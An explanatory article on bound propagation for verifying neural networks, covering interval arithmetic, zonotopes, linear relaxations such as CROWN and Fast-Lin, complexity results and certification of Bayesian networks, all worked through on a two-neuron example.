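# Bound propagation through neural networks with fixed and probabilistic weights

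## What does bound propagation compute, and why is it needed?

Bound propagation is a family of methods for computing lower and upper limits on the outputs of a neural network. The user chooses a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The method computes limits for each value in the network's first layer, uses those to derive limits for the second layer, and so on to the output. The limits hold for every input in the set, including the infinitely many that are never tested. An engineer can use them to prove, for instance, that a classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered copy of a road sign image.

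Interest in such proofs grew because attackers can often fool trained networks with adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Many defences stopped the attacks of their day but later failed against attacks tailored to them. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) gives this cycle as the motive for methods that come with proofs. A proof about every input in a set also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as their inputs stay inside the set.

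### The network and the specification

A feed-forward network alternates two kinds of step. An affine map multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. An activation function then transforms each resulting number separately. If a(0) = x is the input, layer k computes

z(k) = W(k) a(k−1) + b(k), a(k) = σ(z(k)).

Each entry of z(k) is the pre-activation of one neuron, its value before the activation function σ is applied. Most verification research concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function. In a classifier, this layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

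It can be hard to tell what even a tiny network computes from its weights. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Bollig builds a network with three hidden neurons that returns the larger of its two inputs, using the identity max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. When Bollig keeps the structure but changes the weights to numbers like 0.33 and 1.13, it is no longer clear what the network computes. Trained networks resemble this second network but have thousands or millions of weights, so anyone who wants to prove something about them must first state the property to be proved.

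A specification consists of a set T of inputs and a set S of outputs that count as safe for them. The network satisfies the specification if it maps every point of T into S. A robustness specification, for example, can require that small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines T as a box, with an interval for each input, and S as the set of outputs y that satisfy a system of linear inequalities, C y + d ≥ 0. This form can also express some properties besides robustness, such as monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output). It does not cover correctness in the everyday sense, because nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a dog". A classifier that labels a picture of a dog and every nearby image as a cat is still robust around that picture.

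For classifiers the specification turns into a question about a minimum. Take an image x0 whose true class is c, and let T be the ball of radius ε around it. If the radius limits the largest change to any single pixel, this "ball" is in fact a box. For every other class j, define the margin

m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

where f_c and f_j are the two scores. An adversarial example is a point of T at which some margin is zero or negative (counting a tie as a failure). If the minimum of m_j over T is positive for every j, there is none. The margin is a linear function of the scores, so one can append it to the network as a final affine map and treat it as an ordinary output. Nor does one need the minimum itself. Any number L_j that provably lies below it will do, so long as L_j is positive. If L_j comes out at 0.4, class j can never win inside the ball. If it comes out at −0.1, the question stays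 open, because either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose to exclude one.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every specification correctly. Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete.

### A small example

One network will serve as an illustration throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. Its two hidden neurons have the pre-activations

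z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2,

and its output is y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). All biases are zero.

The exact range of y is easy to find by hand. A sum of two ReLUs equals the largest of four expressions, one for each way in which the two neurons can be on or off:

y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

None of the four can exceed 2 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the first is always 0, so y stays within [0, 2]. It reaches 0 at x1 = −1, x2 = 0, where both neurons are off, and 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1, where y = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2.

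Suppose the safe outputs are those with y ≤ 2.5. The true range is [0, 2], so the specification holds and a complete method will certify it. A sound method that returns [−0.5, 3.2] is correct, because this range contains the true one, but it cannot certify the specification because 3.2 exceeds 2.5. The gap between the two ranges measures how loose the method is.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

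It is tempting to try many inputs and see whether any of them fails. A failure does settle the matter, since one bad input refutes the specification. A run of successes settles nothing, because a ReLU network can misbehave on a very small region. The function

s(x) = [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − δ) + ReLU(x − a − 2δ)] / δ

uses three neurons. It is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2δ, where it rises to 1 and falls again. With δ equal to one millionth, a hundred thousand random test points between 0 and 1 would all miss the spike about four times in five. And that is with a single input. The traffic-sign images that Wicker and colleagues study have 2,352 input values each, so a box around one image has 2^2352 corners, roughly 10^708, and a failure need not sit at a corner.

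A finer grid still leaves points unchecked. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*, checking discrete points proves a property only on the assumption that those points represent the region between them. Adversarial attacks search more effectively than a grid, usually by following gradients, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the region contains no adversarial examples. According to Li and colleagues, a network's true robustness lies between the overestimate from attacks and the underestimate from verification.

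### Why exact answers are expensive

Exact verification is possible for ReLU networks. If we fix which neurons are on and which are off, each ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the network becomes linear, and a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a bad input exists with that on/off pattern. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n such patterns. A neuron whose pre-activation keeps one sign over the whole input set needs no case distinction, so the number of patterns to check depends on the unstable neurons, whose pre-activation bounds include both negative and positive values. Both hidden neurons in the example are unstable.

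Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem, and finding one for any of them would give one for all of them. Their conclusion was right, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The original proof used the bad input itself as evidence for a "yes" answer, but a real number may take unboundedly many digits to write down, so Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern instead. The original proof also relied on a small sub-network to force each input to be nearly 0 or nearly 1, but that sub-network accepted every value between them.

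Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that shows the source of the hardness in a few lines. Take a graph, and ask how to divide its vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. This is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. Now build a network with one input in [0, 1] per vertex and two ReLUs per edge, so that an edge between vertices i and j contributes

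ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) = |xi − xj|.

The sum over all edges is convex in each input separately, so we can always move an input to either 0 or 1 without lowering the output. The maximum therefore occurs at a corner of the box. At a corner, an edge contributes 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the network's largest output equals the size of the best cut, which is 2 for a triangle. A method that always found the exact upper bound would therefore solve Max-Cut, even for large graphs.

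The construction has only one hidden layer, and the problem stays hard under several other restrictions. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove hardness for two layers and one output over any input set that contains an open region, so the hardness does not depend on the set having an unusual shape. (They write "coNP-hard" because they ask whether all inputs are safe, rather than whether a bad one exists.) Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that the problem remains NP-complete when no layer has more than four neurons, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to networks of that width with a single input between 0 and 1. Soltanalian proves that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, adding small random noise to every weight does not make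 exact verification efficient for all networks, so the hardness does not depend on delicate coincidences among the weights. A fixed cap on the number of ReLUs does help, as Sälzer and Lange note, but few useful networks would meet it.

These results describe the worst case, and practical problems can be easier. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, because their solver could avoid deciding whether most of the ReLUs were on or off. Still, networks of 300 neurons are very small, and accepting an approximation with a guarantee doesn't remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always certify even a constant fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify.

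So verifiers give up some tightness for speed. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the computation exact methods need grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case, while the least demanding form of bound propagation needs about as much computation as running the network a few times. That form, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound, and passes them from input to output. Linear bound propagation (LBP) uses linear functions as bounds and, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes it, passes them from the output back to the input. Neither is complete, but both can be used within a complete method. Current verifiers do this, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), by splitting a problem into cases, bounding each case, and splitting again where a bound is too loose.

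### Networks whose weights are uncertain

So far each weight has been a single number. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead. Its designer starts from a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses what weights are plausible before any data arrive. The training data D then reweight it by Bayes' rule,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w),

where p(D | w) is the probability of the observed data if the weights were w. The result is the posterior. It gives high probability to weights that explain the data well, and it stays wide wherever the data leave the weights undetermined.

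Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Gaussian variational inference chooses, from a family of normal distributions, the one closest to the posterior under some measure of divergence. In the common version, the weights are independent and each has its own mean and standard deviation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It uses simulated physical motion to guide a random walk through weight space whose long-run distribution is the posterior, and it returns a finite list of weight vectors. It is usually more accurate but slower than Gaussian variational inference.

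A BNN predicts by averaging over the posterior. For regression, the prediction is the mean output, E[f^w(x)], with w drawn from the posterior. For classification, the softmax function converts each network's scores into probabilities, and the prediction is the class with the highest average probability. If the plausible networks give conflicting predictions for an input, the averaged probabilities become less extreme, and a user can treat this as a warning.

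That warning is the main appeal of BNNs for safety-critical work, and in experiments it has often flagged adversarial examples. But Wicker and colleagues note that attackers can target the uncertainty estimate along with the prediction. BNNs provably resist gradient-based attacks given infinite data, infinitely wide layers and perfect training, but no actual network meets those conditions. Wicker and colleagues therefore compute bounds for particular trained BNNs. For a 50 km/h sign, they proved that the averaged probability of "speed limit" is at least 0.81 for every image within 2/255 of the original in each input value. For a nonsense sign, they proved that no class reaches 0.75 for any image within the same distance, so the network remains unsure.

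Probabilistic robustness, P_safe, is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe for every input in T. Decision robustness means that the averaged prediction is safe for every input in T.

Both require bounds that hold over sets of weights as well as sets of inputs. A pre-activation then contains products of two unknowns, whereas with fixed weights it is a sum of constants times unknowns. This makes verification harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether some weights in given intervals can produce an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem at least as hard as any in NP and probably harder. This holds even for networks without nonlinear activations, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed, and even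 when the intervals are narrow.

### Guarantees and estimates

We can also estimate P_safe by sampling. If we draw 300 networks from the posterior and verify each one over T, we might find that all 300 are safe. The probability of this result would be at most 0.99^300, about 4.9 percent, if P_safe were 0.99 or less, so we could say with 95 percent confidence that P_safe exceeds 0.99. Such a statistical bound holds with probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, and an unlucky draw can make it false without any sign of error. Earlier work on BNNs gave bounds of this kind.

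The bounds of Wicker and colleagues hold with certainty, so they have no failure probability δ. If they establish that P_safe is at least 0.7, the 0.7 is a probability over networks, whereas δ is the probability that a statistical bound is wrong. The guaranteed bound is often lower than the statistical one because it counts only weights that the method has shown to be safe. It applies to the posterior the engineer actually has, which is a fitted Gaussian or a list of samples. If that posterior is a poor fit to the exact one, the bound is still valid but less informative.

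## How do intervals pass through a network?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in a network's calculation with an interval that contains it. Ordinary arithmetic then gives way to interval arithmetic, whose rules Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives from elementary facts about inequalities. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then

- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d];
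- −x lies in [−b, −a];
- x·y lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

Multiplying by a fixed weight is a special case of the third rule. A positive weight scales both ends of the interval, and a negative weight also swaps them. A network with fixed weights needs only this special case and addition. When the weights are also intervals, the network needs the full product rule.

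### Affine layers and activation functions

For an affine layer it is convenient to describe an interval by its centre (the midpoint) and its radius (half the width). If the incoming values have centres c and radii r, both vectors, the outgoing intervals have

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. Take z = 3a1 − 2a2 + 1, with a1 in [0, 2] and a2 in [1, 2]. The centres are 1 and 1.5, so the new centre is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The radii are 1 and 0.5, so the new radius is 3 + 1 = 4, and z lies in [−3, 5].

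The proof takes one line. If every incoming value a_j is within r_j of c_j, then neuron i differs from its new centre by

|Σ_j W_ij (a_j − c_j)| ≤ Σ_j |W_ij| r_j,

which is the new radius. Equality holds when each a_j sits at the end of its interval that matches the sign of W_ij, so nobody can improve the bound for a single neuron without knowing more about the inputs than the box.

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease, so each maps the interval [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)], where σ is the function. A function that falls and then rises, such as GELU, can have its minimum inside the interval, so an implementation must check that point as well as the two ends.

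Soundness follows by induction over the layers. The input lies in its box by assumption, and if the values entering a layer lie in their box, the two rules ensure that the values leaving it do too. The proof requires exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a computed lower bound can end up slightly above the true minimum. Moore avoids this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

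Interval propagation takes little computation, because Wc + b is an ordinary forward step applied to the centre and |W| r is one more matrix multiplication of the same size. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) therefore estimate that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Working with lower and upper ends directly would take four multiplications per layer, because positive and negative weights need different ends. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds without bounds and 3.5 seconds with them.

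This makes intervals a useful first step for methods that take more computation, many of which need rough bounds on each neuron before they can begin. For instance, *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) gets its starting bounds from plain IBP and then refines the output bound by gradient steps.

### History

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. According to Hansen's *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore* (2001), Moore conceived it in the spring of 1958 and by January 1959 had written a report at Lockheed on implementing it on a computer. His Stanford dissertation followed in 1962 and his book *Interval Analysis* in 1966. Gowal and colleagues also cite a 1958 paper on interval algebra by Teruo Sunaga.

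Interval arithmetic was originally used to keep track of rounding errors. One of Moore's examples is the recurrence I_n = 1 − n·I_(n−1), which should go from I_0 = 0.632… to I_7 = 0.112…. Rounding I_0 to 0.63 and computing the rest exactly gives 10.8 instead. Starting from the interval [0.63, 0.64] gives [−39.6, 10.8], which is so wide that the answer is clearly worthless. Moore also describes a physicist who blamed rounding for some implausible results. An interval version of the program showed that rounding had changed no result by more than one unit in the sixth decimal digit, and the physicist's equations turned out to be wrong.

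Several groups brought these ideas to neural networks around 2018. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation, a program-analysis framework that encloses sets of possible values in simple shapes. If the shapes are boxes, the result is interval arithmetic. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) used such enclosures to train networks. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues reported that they could train large networks with strong guarantees using boxes, the simplest enclosure, even though box bounds are often loose on networks trained in the ordinary way.

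### Intervals on the example network

In the example network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The first layer computes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. All its weights have absolute value 1, so each pre-activation has centre 0 and radius 2, which is the interval [−2, 2]. ReLU turns this into [0, 2] for each hidden neuron. The output is the sum of the two hidden values, so its interval is [0, 4].

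The true range is [0, 2], so IBP cannot certify the specification y ≤ 2.5.

Every interval is exact until the last step, where the error arises. z1 and z2 each reach both −2 and 2, and each hidden value covers [0, 2]. But the two hidden neurons share their inputs and cannot both be at their maximum, because z1 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and z2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the hidden neurons' sum never exceeds 2.

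As the inputs range over their square, the pair (z1, z2) covers a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two intervals give the square around that diamond, which has twice its area. After the ReLUs, the true set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), but the box also contains (2, 2), which the network cannot reach. The bound of 4 comes from this point. Moore used the term "wrapping effect" for the enlargement caused by enclosing a tilted shape in an upright box.

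### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable. For example, x − x is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1] the rules give [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], which is the correct range of x − x′ when x and x′ vary independently over [−1, 1].

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable in a formula as a separate variable that can take any value in the original interval. If the formula is built from continuous operations, interval arithmetic returns the exact range of this new formula. That range contains the original formula's range, because the separate variables can take equal values. The dependency problem is the amount by which the new range exceeds the original. There is no excess if every variable occurs only once, as in Moore's recurrence. An error in I_0 grows by a factor of 1·2·…·7 = 5,040 by I_7, so if the starting interval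 is 0.01 wide, the exact range of I_7 is 50.4 wide.

The example network's formula contains each input twice. With separate copies it becomes

y′ = ReLU(p1 + p2) + ReLU(q1 − q2),

with all four variables in [−1, 1]. This function does reach 4, at p1 = p2 = q1 = 1 and q2 = −1. So [0, 4] is the exact range of a different network, one whose hidden neurons have separate inputs. In a fully connected network an input occurs once for every path that leads from it to the output. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, that makes a million copies of every input, which is one reason why the bounds loosen with depth.

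In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) build ReLU networks from a few elementary operations. Their definitions show that intervals lose information when a value is copied, while addition, multiplication by a constant and ReLU all have exact interval versions. If x lies in [−1, 1], the pair (x, x) lies on the diagonal of a square, but the smallest box around the diagonal is the whole square.

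Interval arithmetic can fail badly even on tiny networks. Mirman and colleagues show a robust network with a single input for which it returns the same output interval, [−1, 1], for the input intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The sign of the output determines the label, and [−1, 1] contains both signs, so interval arithmetic cannot determine the label for any of the three regions.

Choosing better weights does not always avoid the problem. Suppose a network must output alternating values of −1 and +1 at nine points spaced two units apart on a line. Mirman and colleagues prove that no network with one hidden ReLU layer can produce these outputs and also allow interval arithmetic to confirm the right sign within half a unit of every point. Some of these networks do have the right sign throughout those ranges, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

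Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) note in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* that the excess shrinks with the width of the input intervals for any function whose rate of change is bounded, which includes every ReLU network. In the example, cutting the interval for x2 in half lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3, and cutting it into quarters lowers it to 2.5, enough to certify y ≤ 2.5. Splitting the intervals takes little computation with two inputs, but the number of boxes doubles with each further input whose interval is halved.

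### Merging the last layer with the specification

Moore observed that two formulas that are equal for ordinary numbers can give intervals of different widths. The formula with fewer repeated variables tends to give the narrower interval. This observation is easy to apply at the output of a classifier.

The obvious way to find a lower bound on the margin f_c − f_j is to bound the two scores separately and subtract the highest possible f_j from the lowest possible f_c. But both scores depend on the same last hidden layer, so this treats the hidden values in one score as unrelated to those in the other. Gowal and colleagues instead subtract the formulas first. If the scores are Wh + b, where h is the vector of last hidden values, the margin is

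(W_c − W_j) h + (b_c − b_j),

where W_c and W_j are the rows of W for the two classes. This is a single affine function of h, so each hidden value occurs only once.

Suppose the example network had a rival class with the score v = ReLU(z1) − 1, while y remained the score of the true class. Separately, y lies in [0, 4] and v lies in [−1, 1], so the margin could be as low as −1 and the proof fails. Subtracting the formulas first gives

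y − v = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z1) + 1 = ReLU(z2) + 1,

which lies in [1, 3], so the true class always wins.

Merging never loosens the bound. The separate calculation gives hidden value h_k a total weight of |W_ck| + |W_jk| in the radius, while the merged one gives it |W_ck − W_jk|, which is never larger. The bound improves most when the two rows are similar. Merging leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so it does not improve the bound for the original specification y ≤ 2.5, where each hidden value already occurs once and the repeated variables are the inputs.

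In practice, merging helps only modestly. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For their smallest network, merging lowered the share of test images that IBP could not certify by 3.88 percentage points, from roughly 30 percent. A better training loss alone lowered it by 4.42 points, and the two together by 5.15, so merging added only about 0.7 points when combined with the better loss. Larger networks gained less. Gowal and colleagues also used the merged bound in training, so the figures partly reflect the networks' adaptation to it as well as the better formula.

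### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of part of what the neurons share. In place of an interval, each neuron gets an affine form, a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols that each range over [−1, 1]:

centre + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + … .

All neurons in a layer use the same symbols, so if e1 raises one neuron and lowers another, the two effects can cancel when a later layer adds them. In 2026, *Differential Zonotopes* still uses this representation to verify robustness over whole input domains.

 

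An affine layer maps affine forms to affine forms and so adds no error, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) states formally. A ReLU whose input keeps one sign also adds no error. An unstable neuron, whose input z has bounds l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. A common choice encloses the graph of the ReLU in a slanted band between the lines λz and λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l), and adds a new symbol for the position within the band.

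In the example, x1 and x2 can serve as the first two symbols. Both neurons have bounds −2 and 2, so λ = 1/2 and

ReLU(z1) becomes (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2,

ReLU(z2) becomes (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2.

The x2 terms cancel in the sum, leaving y = 1 + x1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound falls from 0 to −1 because the band includes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. Zonotopes are therefore not always tighter than intervals. Since both methods give valid bounds, one can compute both and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound, which here gives [0, 3].

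Zonotopes require more storage and computation than intervals because they track more symbols. IBP stores two numbers per neuron. A zonotope for a traffic-sign image can need 2,352 coefficients per neuron for the inputs alone, plus one for each unstable neuron in earlier layers, and every affine layer must multiply all of them by its weights. For a network with l layers of w neurons, Li and colleagues report that computation grows as l·w³ for zonotopes and as l·w² for intervals.

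## How do linear relaxations give tighter bounds?

Zonotopes enclose every unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Linear bound propagation (LBP) allows the two lines to have different slopes. It also substitutes numbers only after bounding the output by a linear function of the network's inputs.

### Relaxing one ReLU

Stable neurons, whose pre-activations keep one sign, again need no approximation. For an unstable neuron, whose pre-activation z has bounds l < 0 < u, LBP uses

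αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the ReLU is convex, its graph never rises above this line between them. Any other valid upper line must also be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so this one is the lowest across the whole interval.

The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. It stays below the graph because αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. The line is exact for negative z when α = 0 and for positive z when α = 1, but no single slope makes it exact for both.

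One way to choose is to make the region between the two lines small. Its area is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2,

which is smallest at α = 1 if u exceeds |l| and at α = 0 if |l| exceeds u. In the example network both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the area is 4 whatever the slope. The rectangle that IBP uses has area 8. Using the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1 together would give a triangle of area 2, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. LBP does without the triangle because its next step can substitute only one linear function for each neuron.

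### The backward pass

To find an upper bound on an output f, LBP starts at the last layer and works back to the input.

1. Write f as a weighted sum of the last hidden values plus a constant. The coefficients are simply the output weights.
2. Replace each hidden value by a line in its pre-activation. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line. If the coefficient is negative, use the lower line, because subtracting something smaller gives something larger.
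3. Replace each pre-activation by its formula, z = Wh + b, where h holds the values of the layer before. This step is exact. Collect the terms, so that each value in h has one coefficient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs x are left.
5. Find the largest value of the resulting linear function over the input set.

Step 2 can only raise the expression and step 3 leaves it unchanged, so the final function is at least f(x) for every x in the set. To get a lower bound on f, we swap the two lines in step 2 and find the smallest value in step 5.

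If the example network's output were ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), the upper bound would need the upper line for the first neuron and, because its sign is negative, the lower line for the second. With lower slope 0, the bound is z1/2 + 1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, the true maximum. With lower slope 1, it is 1 − x1/2 + 3·x2/2, which can reach 3.

Step 3 makes LBP's bounds tighter than interval bounds. If an input reaches the output along several paths, LBP adds up its coefficients before substituting the input bounds, so opposite effects cancel.

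Step 5 is called concretisation. Let the final function be Λ·x + d, and let the input set be a ball of radius ε around x0. For a change δ to the input, Hölder's inequality states that

|Λ·δ| ≤ ‖Λ‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |v_i|^p, and ‖v‖_∞ is the largest |v_i|. Some δ always achieves equality, so the maximum over the ball is exactly

Λ·x0 + ε‖Λ‖_q + d,

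and the minimum has a minus sign in front of ε. Take Λ = (3, 4) and ε = 1. If each input can change by up to 1 (p = ∞), the function can rise by 3 + 4 = 7. If the Euclidean length of the change is at most 1 (p = 2), it can rise by 5, and if the absolute changes add up to at most 1 (p = 1), by 4.

The input set need not be a ball. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) let an attacker swap a limited number of words in a sentence for synonyms. A linear function of the sentence is a sum with one term per word. To find its exact minimum without listing every altered sentence, they go through the words in order and record the lowest possible total after i words with j swaps.

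### Linear bounds on the example network

Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line for each hidden neuron is (z + 2)/2 = z/2 + 1. Both output weights are +1, so the upper bound uses the upper line twice:

y ≤ z1/2 + 1 + z2/2 + 1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, and the bound is at most 3. For the lower bound, both neurons use their lower lines:

y ≥ αz1 + αz2 = 2α·x1,

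which can fall to −2α. Slope 0 gives a lower bound of 0, which is exact, and slope 1 gives −2.

With slope 0, LBP returns [0, 3], compared with [0, 4] from IBP and a true range of [0, 2]. This is still too loose to prove the specification y ≤ 2.5. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both pre-activations and both hidden values equal 1, but each upper line is at 1.5.

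With slope 1, LBP has a looser lower bound than IBP, so linear bounds are not automatically tighter. Xu and colleagues note that with slope 0, the result is never looser than IBP's. This is because both lines then stay inside the rectangle that IBP uses.

### Why every layer needs its own bounds

The upper line depends on l and u, so LBP must bound a neuron's pre-activation before relaxing the neuron. The input set gives exact bounds for the first layer. For the second layer, the usual approach is to treat each neuron as an output and run a backward pass from it, using the first layer's lines. The third layer uses the lines of the first two, and so on.

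Loose bounds at this stage significantly loosen the final bound. If we only knew that z1 and z2 lie in [−3, 3], the upper line would be (z + 3)/2 and the bound on y would become x1 + 3. Its maximum would be 4, no better than IBP. Tight bounds can also show that a neuron is stable, which removes its approximation error.

These extra passes account for most of the computation. In a network with m layers of n neurons, a backward pass for a whole layer multiplies an n × n matrix of coefficients by an n × n weight matrix at each step, which takes about n³ multiplications. The pass for layer k has k such steps, so the total over all layers is of order m²n³, as Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. IBP needs only about m·n². For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, LBP does roughly 4,000 times as much arithmetic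 as IBP.

That is still manageable. On an image classifier of this size, Zhang and colleagues needed 17 to 22 seconds per image on a single processor core. That includes the time they spent searching for the largest radius they could certify, which meant trying a radius, recomputing all the bounds and adjusting the radius.

One way to reduce computation is to take the hidden layers' bounds from IBP and run the backward pass only from the output. According to Xu and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as K ordinary runs of the network for a classifier with K classes. The output bound is looser because the lines are computed from looser intervals.

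### The family of linear methods

Several groups arrived at this procedure independently, and for ReLU networks their methods differ mainly in the lower slope.

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) derives its bounds from linear programming. If we enclose every unstable ReLU in its triangle, finding the smallest possible margin becomes a linear program. Every linear program has a dual problem, and for a minimisation, any permitted setting of the dual's variables gives a valid lower bound on the minimum. Wong and Kolter therefore compute one permitted setting in a single backward pass through the network instead of solving the dual. They also point out that the bound can be used to detect adversarial examples. If it proves that no allowed change to an image alters its label, the image cannot be an adversarial example,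 so the system flags only the images for which the proof fails. This catches every adversarial example within the chosen radius but also raises some false alarms.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives similar bounds directly from an upper and a lower line for each ReLU, without using the dual problem. Its method, Fast-Lin, uses the same slope for both lines, u/(u − l). On small networks, the radius Fast-Lin certified was within a factor of two to three of the exact radius from Katz and colleagues' solver, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, its radius was usually within about 10 percent of the one certified by linear programming.

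CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, lets the two slopes differ and sets the lower line's slope to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the lines. This raised the certified radius over Fast-Lin's by 19 to 21 percent on a four-layer handwritten-digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, and by 26 percent on the seven-layer image classifier. CROWN took up to about twice as long as Fast-Lin. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, chooses its slopes by the same criterion.

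Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that these methods are all versions of one algorithm. In its backward pass, Wong and Kolter's dual multiplies positive and negative coefficients by different slopes, as step 2 does, and one of those slopes is α. Setting α to Fast-Lin's or CROWN's value reproduces that method exactly.

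| Method | Lower slope α for an unstable ReLU | Lower bound on y in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's dual | free, between 0 and 1 | −2α |
| Fast-Lin | u/(u − l) | −1 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area | 0 or −2 (a tie) |
| α-CROWN | adjusted by gradient steps | 0 |

The zonotope calculation also gave −1, because its lines have the same slopes as Fast-Lin's. The tie arises because u equals |l|. Zhang and colleagues break it by choosing slope 1, which is the worse choice here. The area around one neuron is only a rough guide to the final bound, because it doesn't reflect how the rest of the network uses that neuron.

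Early methods needed a new derivation and new code for each type of network. Xu and colleagues developed auto_LiRPA, a library that applies LBP to any network that can be written as a graph of operations. Each operation has its own rule for passing linear bounds backward. If several later operations use the same value, the library adds their coefficients before going further back. The procedure resembles backpropagation, but it passes back bounds instead of gradients. Weights can also be uncertain inputs to the graph, which matters for Bayesian networks.

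### Forward and backward variants

Linear bounds can also be computed from input to output. In this forward mode, every neuron gets a lower and an upper linear function of the network's inputs, and each layer's functions are computed from those of the layer before. Forward mode takes a single sweep, and its functions provide the pre-activation bounds used by the next layer. But it stores a coefficient for every input at every neuron, which takes a lot of memory for a traffic-sign image with 2,352 input values. By comparison, a backward pass from the output stores only one coefficient per neuron for each class.

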